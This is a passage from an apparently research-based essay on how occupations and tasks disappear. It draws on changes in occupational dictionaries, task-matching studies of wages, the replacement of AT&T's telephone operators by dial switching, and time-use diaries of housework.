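Typing was mostly transferred from typists to other people, though retyping a whole page to make a few corrections did become obsolete. Neither change is visible in a census table, because an engineer who types a report still counts as an engineer and a person who types a message to a friend isn't working. The combined category of typists and secretaries also makes it impossible to see when the number of typists began to fall, since growth in the number of secretaries could have hidden the decline.

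### Turnover of job titles

Researchers often use the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to study the work within an occupation in more detail. The US Department of Labor published five editions between 1939 and 1991, based partly on visits in which analysts watched people work and recorded what they did. Althobaiti, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2022) transcribed and compared all five.

One study found that, on average, 1.67% of titles appeared or disappeared per year between editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Actors, tutors and underwriters were in all five editions, for example, but media clerks and tape librarians appeared only from 1965. If that rate held linearly, hardly any title would last the sixty years that Bessen studied. Yet about 86% of the census occupations lasted that long, if the press counts are right. A forecaster could therefore get very different base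 rates for how often jobs disappear, depending on whether a job means a census category or a Dictionary title.

Much of the turnover may come from editorial changes. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles shrank from 29,856 titles in 1965 to 12,625 in 1977, but the American economy cannot have lost more than half its kinds of work in twelve years. Most of the 1965 titles were cross-references to other entries. When Althobaiti and colleagues excluded these, the number of jobs with their own description rose slightly, from 11,312 to 11,996.

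Job titles can also change while the work stays the same, so the researchers matched each job to the most similar description in every other edition, regardless of title. The average similarity of these matches, where 1 means identical, fell by 0.017 for every year between editions, which suggests that more than the names had changed. But the average description also grew from 51 words in 1939 to 99 in 1991, which would probably have lowered the similarity even for unchanged jobs.

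The comparison gives every job title the same weight, whether it covered a dozen workers or a hundred thousand. Althobaiti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of technology from those of offshoring, regulation and changes in how firms organise work.

Records of new job titles may also help predict which occupations will decline. Autor and three co-authors (2024) tracked the titles added to US censuses from 1940 to 2018. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, 2026) summarises the study as finding that innovations that augmented workers encouraged new kinds of work, while innovations that automated tasks slowed their emergence. If so, an occupation being automated might stop gaining new specialities before it loses many workers. That would give forecasters an earlier signal than employment does, though nobody seems to have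 tested it.

Statistical agencies can be slow to recognise new work. Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that US agencies did not recognise the job of web designer before 1990, data scientist before 2018 or sommelier before 2010. Restaurants had employed sommeliers for generations by then, so the date a title is listed may be a poor guide to when the work began. Agencies are probably also slow to remove titles when the work disappears.

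### Matching tasks over four decades

Much of the change in American work has taken place within occupations, as in the German surveys that Autor cites. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) used the text of job advertisements from 1960 to 2000 to track the decline of routine tasks. It found that changes within occupations mattered at least as much as workers moving between occupations.

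To find out which tasks ended, researchers compare the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 version of O\*NET, which replaced it. The two almost never use the same words for the same task, so Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, turned every task statement into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They treated a 1977 task as retained if the same occupation had a 2018 task within a fixed distance of it, and as removed otherwise. They set that distance after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

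Autor and Thompson give the file clerk as an example. In 1977 the job could include operating a keypunch, a machine that recorded data as holes in cards. Their method classed this task as removed because it found no similar task in 2018, and it classed entering data into computer systems, a 2018 task, as new. Both results are correct if the activity is punching cards. If the activity is typing in data so that a machine can process it, file clerks did it in both years and only the equipment changed.

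Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon found a harder case. The 1977 statement "Counts bananas" and the later "Counts or weighs and bundles items" have a similarity score below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Autor and Thompson's cut-off corresponds to a score of about 0.55 for embeddings of this kind, so a pair like this could fall on either side of it. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon decided that the two statements describe the same activity, because the second is only a broader version of the first. That seems reasonable in this case, but if a general phrase about items is enough for a specialised task to count as surviving, very few tasks will ever count as gone.

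Their own method begins with the same two sources and the same embeddings. By the count in the text they had 134,897 task statements, though the abstract gives 196,563. Simplifying the wording, for instance by removing punctuation and word endings, reduced these to 98,937 distinct statements. They then read through close matches by hand and identified four things that can happen to a task:

- It can reappear in different words, like the bananas.
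- A broader task can absorb it. In 1977 one worker read work orders to find the tolerances for metal tubes, and O\*NET has only a general statement about reading work orders.
- It can split into several tasks. Customising a car became one task of agreeing the changes with the customer and another of installing the equipment.
- It can have no counterpart at all, like a 1977 task that involved hanging test skeins on a board.

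There were too many statements to sort by hand, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini. For each statement without an exact match, the model received a list of the most similar statements from the other year and chose one of the four outcomes. The researchers added a link between two statements if their similarity was more than seven standard deviations above the usual level for one of them.

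No matching method can fully correct for the differences between the two sources. The 1977 Dictionary supplied 114,873 of the statements and O\*NET only 20,024, so some 1977 tasks may lack a counterpart simply because O\*NET describes work in less detail.

Another problem is that the researchers instructed the language model to class a 1977 task as declined only if it had no equivalent and its absence could plausibly be due to automation, obsolescence or a similar decline in human work. The model had to guess the cause from the wording alone, so its answers aren't independent evidence that technology ended the tasks. The researchers got much the same results when they repeated the analysis with a different model that only judged whether two statements were similar, so their findings on wages don't seem to depend on these guesses.

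### Leaving an occupation or leaving the economy

Unlike Autor and Thompson's measure, the links between task statements let Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon distinguish tasks that left one occupation from tasks that left the whole economy. They count a 1977 task as removed from an occupation if it has no link to any 2018 task in that occupation, and as removed from the economy only if it has no link to a 2018 task in any occupation. If secretaries stopped retyping managers' letters, for example, the task would count as removed from their occupation, but it would count as removed from the economy only if no other occupation did it.

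The second group is the closest thing in these records to a list of eliminated activities, but it combines tasks that nobody needs anymore with tasks that machines now perform. It also includes tasks that customers now do themselves, because O\*NET describes only jobs. It can miss tasks that have nearly disappeared, because a task that has lost 95% of its workers can stay in O\*NET, just as a census category can remain in use.

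Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon compared task changes with pay in 302 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The share of tasks that an occupation had dropped made almost no difference to its wages, but the share that had disappeared from the whole economy made a small difference. Occupations where this second share was ten percentage points higher had wage growth about 0.6 points lower over the 38 years. Occupations where the share of tasks new to the economy was ten points higher had wage growth about 1.1 points higher. Both links weakened or disappeared when the researchers adjusted wages for workers' education, age, sex and race, so part of the pattern may reflect a change in who did the jobs.

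The association was much stronger for occupational uniqueness, the extent to which an occupation's tasks differ from those of other occupations. Within broad groups such as clerical work or transport, a rise of one standard deviation in uniqueness was associated with adjusted wages about 45% higher. Without either the adjustment or the comparison within groups, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

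Occupations also did worse if they lost tasks that only they performed. Ten extra points of such losses were associated with adjusted wages about 28% lower, and ten extra points of added tasks that other occupations already performed were associated with wages 64% lower. Because these differences are so large, the shares probably vary by far less than ten points in most cases, so the direction is more informative than the size. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon suggest that workers with rare tasks are harder to replace and can bargain for higher pay. They stress that the results are associations and leave the causes of the task changes to later research.

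For predicting elimination, the most useful result may be that the number of tasks an occupation drops is only weakly related to its pay. This suggests that counting the tasks a machine could take over is unlikely to be very informative either. Which tasks were dropped, and which remain, seems to matter more.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In their theory, automation's effect on an occupation depends on whether machines take over its easier tasks or its harder ones. If machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If machines take over the harder tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks.

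Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary of each task statement. Words that are rare in ordinary reading and mostly confined to one subject, such as "luminance", count as signs of expertise, while common words such as "color" don't. The measure has obvious flaws, such as giving executives low scores because their tasks are described vaguely, for example as improving efficiency. Still, occupations with higher scores paid more in both 1980 and 2018, even among occupations whose workers had similar education.

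Their main example is a pair of occupations that computers might have seemed equally likely to destroy. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Software could do much of both. The results, with hourly wages adjusted for inflation, were very different:

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Wage in 1980 | Wage in 2018 |
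|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%, whereas the number of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson explain that software took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with the problems that needed specialised knowledge. It took over the tracking and pricing that had been the difficult part of the inventory clerks' work, leaving mainly counting and stocking.

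Autor and Thompson found that, across 303 occupations, wages tended to rise and employment to fall where the tasks removed and added between 1977 and 2018 raised the expertise a job required. The reverse happened where required expertise declined. Separately from expertise, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change in expertise from its routine tasks in 1977 alone, before most computerisation happened. Wages and employment moved in the same directions with this predicted change.

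Other explanations fit the two clerk occupations nearly as well. Software may have made accounting clerks so productive that firms needed fewer of them, as the theory of demand elasticity would suggest. Autor and Thompson's model excludes this by assuming that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, but they accept that it is plausible. Inventory clerks may have multiplied because online shops built warehouses, regardless of whether the work became easier or harder. Also, in the model, expertise in an automated task is no longer needed anywhere, but the data show only that the task is no longer listed for a particular occupation.

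Neither occupation came close to elimination as defined here, though the number of accounting clerks fell by about half relative to population. A forecaster in 1980 who knew only that computers could do much of both jobs would have had no reason to expect one to shrink and the other to nearly triple.

Autor and Thompson also use their theory to predict how warehouse work will change. Amazon is trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over the simple physical tasks that earlier software left to people. Autor and Thompson expect fewer jobs to remain, and expect those jobs to be more technical and better paid, the reverse of what happened to inventory clerks.

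## The replacement of telephone operators at AT&T

Census tables rarely show why an occupation shrank, but researchers know which machine replaced American telephone operators and, in hundreds of cities, when it came into use. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used those dates to find out what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators after them. They also asked why AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, took until 1978 to finish installing a kind of machine that dates from 1889.

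### The work at the switchboard

The first telephone exchanges opened in 1878 with teenage boys at the switchboards. The boys were often rude, and companies began replacing them with women that September, according to Historic New England's *Women in the Workplace* (2023). By 1910 about 90% of telephone operators were women.

Each customer's line ended at a switchboard in the local exchange, and an operator connected two customers by plugging a wire into the right socket. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how large exchanges divided this work. An "A" operator watched for the light that signalled a waiting caller, asked for the number and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other person and completed the connection. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, or about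 one every four seconds. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers or helped callers who had reached the wrong person.

### What the dial did and what the caller did

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In the system that developed from his invention, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical signals to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches to connect the call.

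The change combined automation with transfer. The machine took over the operators' main task, connecting calls, but callers now had to enter the number themselves. Telephone companies taught people to dial through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations, and some customers resented having to do it. Timing and billing went to other workers or to new procedures. Operators kept long-distance, information and emergency calls, which needed more experience.

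Whether dialling eliminated an activity depends partly on whether callers' time counts. Americans made about 30 billion calls a year around 1930. If dialling each one took ten seconds, callers would have spent about 83 million hours a year on it. The industry's 182,000 operators, at 2,000 hours each, worked about 364 million hours. Dialling would therefore have taken nearly a quarter as much time as operating, so the time spent "connecting telephone calls" could not have fallen by 90% if callers' time counts. But callers had always spent a few seconds telling the operator the number, so dialling added less than ten seconds per call. If the activity is instead defined as "connecting calls at a switchboard", callers' time doesn't count, and the activity could disappear completely.

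### Cities that switched at different times

AT&T's regional companies decided separately when to convert each exchange to dial. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used differences like this to separate the effect of automation from everything else that was changing for working women.

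AT&T had no complete list of the dates when cities switched to automatic exchanges, so Feigenbaum and Gross combined a company document with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because places of that size usually converted all at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census. Feigenbaum and Gross compared the change among women aged 16 to 25 in cities that switched with the change in cities that had not. Each census covered a new cohort of young women, so the comparison shows how the switch affected those who reached this age afterward.

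Larger cities switched to dial earlier, so the dates weren't random. A growing city might both need dial sooner and have more new jobs for women. The results held when Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for city size and for the job growth predicted by each city's mix of industries. Before the switch, women's employment had also followed similar trends in the cities that switched and the comparison cities. A few unmeasured differences could remain, but they could explain the results only if they appeared just when dial did.

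After a switch, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, almost immediately. The second paper reports smaller falls in roughly the same cities, about 41% for women aged 16 to 25 and 28% for older women. It describes the overall decline as nearly 50%, but that estimate is in log points and is equivalent to a 36% decline. None of these declines reaches 90%, because exchanges still needed operators for calls the machine couldn't handle.

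The national totals look quite different from the local ones:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Bell system telephones on dial | Young, white, American-born women as a share of telephone-industry operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | almost none | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | almost none | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% | 59% |
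| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 60% | 28% |

Between 1920 and 1930, the Bell system, AT&T's network of regional companies, put nearly a third of its telephones on dial, yet the number of operators in the industry rose by 35%. That number fell by 16% in the 1930s, but hotels, hospitals and large firms hired operators for their own switchboards, so the total for all industries fell by only about 5%. The biggest change was in who did the work, as companies hired few beginners and the operators who remained were older and more often married.

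### Young women who arrived after the switch

Telephone operating was a common first job. In 1920 it employed about 2% of all working women and 4% of young, white, American-born ones, and turnover was as high as 40% a year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. Switching to dial therefore eliminated a job that many more girls would have held than were working as operators at any one time.

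Even so, young women's overall employment doesn't appear to have fallen. After a switch, the share of all young, white, American-born women who worked as operators dropped by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.43, so Feigenbaum and Gross can reject a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10% significance level, rather than the usual 5%. The best estimate is roughly no effect, but the data can't quite exclude the possibility that most of the lost jobs were never replaced.

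Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5, with small increases in beauty parlours and in jobs operating office machines. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Women aged 16 to 20 mostly went into restaurants, while those aged 21 to 25 were slightly more likely to become secretaries. The occupations that young women held after a switch paid about 1% less on average, or 2% less for the younger group.

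That average uses typical pay for each occupation, so it would miss a general fall in wages. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for one in the 1940 census, the first to record earnings, and found none. But only 72 cities had switched at the right time for the main comparison, and the data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

It's less clear why other jobs grew. Cheaper telephone service can't explain it, because companies usually raised their rates after a switch. The time saved was also small, at less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Young white women didn't take a larger share of the substitute occupations from other groups either. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the workers who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. Feigenbaum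 and Gross suggest, for example, that a doctor who wanted a stenographer might no longer have had to compete with the telephone company for one. The working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) also reported that newspaper job advertisements for these occupations increased after a switch.

The explanation rests partly on ruling out others, and restaurant work did not spread into new industries in a similar way. The outcome for young women also depended on the local economy. Their employment fell after the switch to dial where the Great Depression was most severe and in cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly hired men.

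### The women already at the switchboard

The operators themselves are harder to trace, because most women changed their surnames when they married and the census has no other lasting identifier. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, between a sixth and a fifth of those they were looking for. They gave extra weight to the kinds of women whom family historians were less likely to have traced. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood, in cities that did and didn't switch.

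In cities where exchanges stayed manual, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. In cities that automated, the proportion was about eight percentage points lower. Most operators would have left within a decade anyway, so turnover absorbed much of the loss. Automation affected those who had stayed longest the most. Among operators aged 26 or over at the start, it reduced the chance of still being an operator by 12 to 14 percentage points and the chance of having any job by about 7 points.

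Former operators who were still working were also worse off. Their occupations typically paid about 5% less than those of comparable operators in cities that hadn't switched, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. These figures again use typical pay for the occupation, and because the census is taken every ten years, it would miss someone who spent three years without work but had a job by the next count. A US Women's Bureau survey from the time gives some idea of what happened between counts. Of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 were working elsewhere. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

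### Ninety years from invention to completion

Strowger's invention had been available for thirty years when AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. The company took nearly sixty more years to convert the rest of its network. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the late start mainly to the number of other activities that relied on operators, and the slow conversion to the size of local markets.

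AT&T had designed almost everything around switchboard operators. Operators wrote the tickets used for billing, so dial service needed another way to record calls. Customers needed new telephones and directories, and exchanges needed new equipment, sometimes in a new building. The company also had to hire and train maintenance staff while keeping enough temporary operators to run the old system until its final day. State regulators had to approve new prices because costs had shifted from wages to machinery. Preparing a single exchange typically took two or three years, although the changeover took only minutes.

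Telephone numbers were a less obvious obstacle. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they could not dial a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial a short code for the exchange. Without some such change, even a reliable switch would have been of little use in a city with several exchanges.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model of interdependent tasks to show, as others have, that a firm may rationally leave a task to people even when a machine could do it more cheaply, if changing that task alone would disrupt the rest. They support this with job records. After local telephone companies adopted mechanical switching, they employed fewer operators and electricians but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. This confirms that mechanization changed work beyond the switchboard. The records can't be used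 to measure how much of the thirty-year delay these connections between tasks caused, because the staffing changes appear only after the delay was over.

AT&T waited partly because the early machines weren't good enough. It began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902, but its trials neither saved money nor gave better service than operators did. Its engineers didn't recommend the machines until 1917, and then only for large cities. Small independent companies had adopted Strowger's system earlier, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. They may have had fewer procedures to change or a greater need for automation.

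Market size mattered because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers. With *n* customers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 customers have just over a billion. In a large city a call often had to pass through several operators, each of whom had to know more of the network. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the cost of manual service is proportional to the number of possible connections, so a market ten times larger saves about a hundred times as much by automating.

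This probably exaggerates the difference, since most pairs of customers never call each other. From 1902 to 1922, when few telephones were on dial, the number of telephones grew sixfold, but the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.7. That is hard to reconcile with costs rising as steeply as in the model, although the figure includes all staff and many small exchanges. The order in which cities switched still fits the general idea well. By 1940, there was at least one dial exchange in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

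AT&T, a regulated monopoly, was slow to automate, though Feigenbaum and Gross think the rules if anything favoured automation, because regulators allowed higher prices to cover capital spending. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia were also slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. None of these countries offers a comparison with a competitive telephone market, so the effect of monopoly on the pace of automation remains unknown.

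### How far one company and one occupation can be a guide

Telephone operators are convenient to study because connecting calls was most of the job, one company made the equipment and employed most of the workers, and each city switched to automatic dialing on a known date. The same features make the occupation unusual. A technology that does a fifth of the tasks in each of fifty occupations would leave no such clear record, and workers might respond differently to it. Feigenbaum and Gross also acknowledge that software, robots and AI could affect a much larger share of employment than telephone switching did.

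Most operators were young and many planned to leave within a few years, so losing the job harmed them less than it would have harmed people halfway through a career. Offices were hiring more women, and white women could get jobs that employers refused to Black women. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The finding that later cohorts did well therefore applies to a group with better alternatives than most women had.

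### Forecasts from 1900, 1920 and 1940

Someone who saw Strowger's machines at work in a few independent exchanges in 1900 could have correctly predicted that machines would one day connect local calls. But the prediction would have looked wrong for decades, because the industry employed two and a half times as many operators in 1930 as in 1910. Someone who expected the change soon after the invention, or who assumed that the largest telephone company would lead it, would have predicted it far too early.

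By 1920 much better evidence was available. AT&T's engineers expected the dial to reduce the number of operators by 70% to 80%, close to the largest falls that Feigenbaum and Gross later found among young women. The engineers also advised starting with large cities, which was a good guide to the order of events. An 80% cut across the whole country would have left 27,000 of the industry's 135,000 operators, but in 1940 there were 153,000. The number of calls had grown by more than a third between 1922 and 1937 alone, and 40% of Bell telephones still had no dial service and relied entirely on operators.

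A forecaster in 1920 would probably also have misjudged who would suffer. The lasting losses fell mainly on experienced operators, whom a forecaster might have expected the company to keep. Girls who left school to find the job gone were the more obvious worry, but on average they found other work.

In 1940 Rose Sullivan told a congressional committee that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. The Bell system had gone from 32% to 60% dial in ten years, and at that pace it would have finished in about 1954. Wartime limits on copper then stopped new installations, but the projection was wrong mainly because the remaining manual exchanges were mostly in small places, where switching to dial saved the least. The last one, on California's Santa Catalina Island, served a population of about 2,000 and closed in June 1978.

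The 1940 census counted 194,000 telephone operators of all kinds, and the number had not yet peaked. *Telephone Operators*, from the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW), reports that AT&T alone had more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. *Operator Photographs*, from the Telecommunications History Group, gives a lower count of more than 250,000 women at switchboards in 1946, including those in private businesses. Operators remained after manual exchanges ended in 1978, because the dial had replaced them only for calls that customers could make themselves.

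## Household chores in time-use diaries

Job records leave out most housework, just as no census counted the time callers spent dialing after they took over that part of the telephone operator's job. Researchers instead measure housework with time-use diaries, which in the United States go back to the 1920s. The diaries show that a few chores have almost vanished. Laundry and cooking take far less time than they did, but they are still part of most people's week. Researchers disagree about how much of the change household machines caused.

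### How a diary survey works

The main current source is the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003. Interviewers telephone one randomly chosen person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and ask them to go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and say how long each activity lasted (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026). Coders then give every activity a six-digit code. About 6,100 people took part in 2025.

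A one-day diary is a poor guide to any one person's habits. A woman who does her washing on Saturdays but whose diary covers a Tuesday appears to do no laundry. The average across thousands of people is still a fair estimate, because the survey runs all year and covers every day of the week. Half the diaries cover weekend days, so the survey weights them to count as two days in seven.

The survey counts only the main activity at each moment. If a father cooks while keeping an eye on a toddler, the time counts as cooking. The bureau asks separately about looking after children under 13 while doing something else, but not about any other simultaneous activity. Time spent watching television while the washing machine runs therefore doesn't count as laundry.

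People report much more housework when asked to estimate their hours than when they keep a diary. *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?* (Bianchi, Milkie and colleagues, 2000) compared diaries with a national survey that asked for estimates. The estimates were 50% higher, though both methods showed similar differences between men and women. Diary entries have to fit into 24 hours, which probably limits overreporting.

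A federal shutdown stopped the interviews in 2025, so there are no diaries for 30 September to 11 November. The bureau used the diaries from 12 November to 30 December to represent the whole quarter. Because that period includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, the 2025 figures may slightly overstate cooking and shopping, although the bureau has found little seasonal variation in the past.

### The diaries of the 1920s

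Between 1924 and 1932 the US Department of Agriculture collected week-long diaries from homemakers. The National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies* quotes Hildegarde Kneeland, who reported the early results. More than 2,000 women had taken part, most of them middle-class farm and village women in touch with college extension services, which taught farming and home economics. A smaller number came from women's clubs in towns and cities. The women averaged just over 51 hours a week on homemaking, and a third of them spent more than 56.

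These women weren't typical Americans. The extension services probably reached few of the poorest families, and a woman with no time to spare was unlikely to keep careful records for a week. The studies covered homemakers, so they also contain little information about husbands or women with full-time jobs. The current survey's average for women, by contrast, includes students, widows and women with full-time jobs.

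Time-use studies also differ in how they categorize activities. Some early researchers counted an hour at the playground with the children as work and others counted it as leisure, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, an article version of the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's argument about household technology. Today's coders count making breakfast for a son as food preparation, watching television with him as leisure, and driving to the supermarket as shopping. Unless the diaries are recoded, a comparison of totals from 1925 and 2025 partly reflects differences in coding rules.

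### Whether housework shrank

Joann Vanek's 1974 Scientific American article *Time Spent in Housework* made the 1920s diaries famous. The sociologist compared their published results with a national survey from the mid-1960s and found that women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, even though electric washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators had spread widely in between. Employed women in the 1960s spent about 26 hours.

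Vanek's finding is compatible with a large fall in the average woman's housework. If, for illustration, one woman in ten had a paid job in the 1920s and one in two had one in the 1960s, Vanek's hours imply that the average fell from 49.4 to 40.5 hours a week. That is a fall of about nine hours, even though full-time housewives were doing three hours more. The housewives of the 1960s were also a more select group than those of the 1920s, because women with small children were the most likely to stay at home.

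Many of the original diaries turned up in the US National Archives. Gershuny and Harms (2016) analysed them alongside more recent diaries from rural women in *Housework now takes much less time*, aiming to refute Vanek. They found two clear trends in opposite directions, one of which was a large fall in the time spent on housework itself. The disagreement comes partly from the dates, because Vanek's comparison stopped in the 1960s and theirs covers 85 years, and partly from the definition of housework. If time spent cooking falls while time spent on other unpaid work grows, a total that includes both may barely change.

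In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey combined diaries from different groups of people to estimate national averages. Her definition of home production includes childcare and shopping. She estimated that women of working age spent about six fewer hours a week on it in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. She also estimated that men of working age spent 13 more hours a week on it in 2005 than in 1900.

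Ramey found that time spent on unpaid work at home, averaged over the entire population, rose slightly, even though women's time fell by 18 hours and men's rose by only 13. The difference must come from other age groups and from a population with fewer children and more old people, who do a lot of housework. In 2025 people aged 65 and over spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, compared with 43 minutes for those aged 15 to 19. A forecaster in 1900 who expected machines to abolish unpaid work at home would have been wrong about the total, even though some chores were about to disappear.

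### Water, coal and home sewing

In 1890 only 24% of American houses had running water and none had central heating, according to *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005). The average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal a year, or roughly 25 gallons and 38 pounds a day. The paper reports only the quantities, but if we guess that each trip for water carried five gallons and took five minutes, fetching water alone took nearly three hours a week.

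Fetching water has almost disappeared from American homes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025), the list that coders use, has no separate code for it under household activities. The nearest example is collecting water from a burst pipe, which is classed as a household emergency. The lexicon still lists shovelling coal and chopping wood, under a heating and cooling code that also covers changing a furnace filter and opening windows. The published tables don't show that code separately, but the group it belongs to, which includes painting, plumbing and hanging pictures, takes about 25 minutes a week in total.

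Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that men had chopped the wood and children had carried much of the water and fuel. Gas, piped water and central heating therefore also relieved husbands and children of many chores, but left the cooking and cleaning to the mother. The 1920s diaries came from homemakers, so they would have missed most of the time husbands and children saved.

Home sewing ended differently, because the work moved to factories. Time-use diaries still have a code for it, which also covers knitting, mending and polishing shoes. The published tables omit this code, but subtraction gives an upper limit. In 2025, women averaged 0.81 hours a day on housework, excluding cooking, of which cleaning, laundry and putting things away took 0.75. That leaves at most 0.06 hours a day for sewing, or about 25 minutes a week, subject to rounding.

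Whether making clothes counts as eliminated depends on whose hours are included. American families spend far less time on it than they once did, but garment workers, many of them in other countries, still sew nearly every shirt. In census tables, the change appeared as growth in the clothing industry.

### Cooking and cleaning

Most chores became easier but did not disappear. Bianchi and colleagues tracked women aged 25 to 64 through four diary surveys from 1965 to 1995. The 2025 tables allow only a rough extension because the 2025 figures cover all women aged 15 and over.

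| Hours a week, women | 1965 | 1995 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 9.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Washing up after meals | 4.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Cleaning the house | 7.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Laundry and ironing | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| All four | 26.8 | 13.9 | 11.3 |

Time spent on the four chores fell by 58% in sixty years, well short of the 90% that defines elimination here. Washing up seems to have nearly vanished by 1995 and then doubled, while house cleaning barely changed for thirty years and then halved. A difference in coding is a more likely cause of these shifts than a change in habits. The current rules count mopping the kitchen floor and cleaning the oven as kitchen clean-up, but another survey could easily have counted both as house cleaning. Combined time on the two chores fell steadily, from 11.7 hours to 7.4 and then 4.6.

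Men took over some of the work. Bianchi and colleagues found that men's total housework roughly doubled between 1965 and 1995, to about ten hours a week. In 2025 men spent 2.9 hours a week cooking and half an hour on laundry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. Some of the fall in the table above is therefore work that moved from wives to husbands, and the combined time men and women spent on these chores fell by less than the figures in the table.

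### Laundry

In 1900, 98% of American households washed their clothes with a 12-cent scrubboard. Someone carried water to the stove, heated it, scrubbed the clothes, rinsed them, wrung them out and hung them up. The clothes were then ironed with heavy flatirons that had to be reheated on the stove again and again.

The best-known measurement of how much labor electricity saved in the home comes from a test of 12 farm wives in 1945 and 1946, supervised by the federal agency for rural electrification. Greenwood and colleagues report the results for one of them, Mrs Verett, who wore a pedometer while washing 38 pounds of clothes both before and after her house got electrical equipment.

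| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Washing and drying | about 4 hours | 41 minutes |
| Ironing | about 4.5 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Distance walked, washing | 3,181 feet | 332 feet |
| Distance walked, ironing | 3,122 feet | 333 feet |

The total fell from 8.5 hours to about 2.4, or by 71%. One woman's results are weak evidence for a national estimate, and an agency set up to bring electricity to farms had an interest in the answer. Mrs Verett also already had a petrol-driven washing machine, so the comparison isn't quite between a washboard and a machine. Along with the electric washer, dryer and iron, she got a piped water system with a heater, and the pipes probably saved much of the walking. Even so, a load of washing clearly took far less work afterwards.

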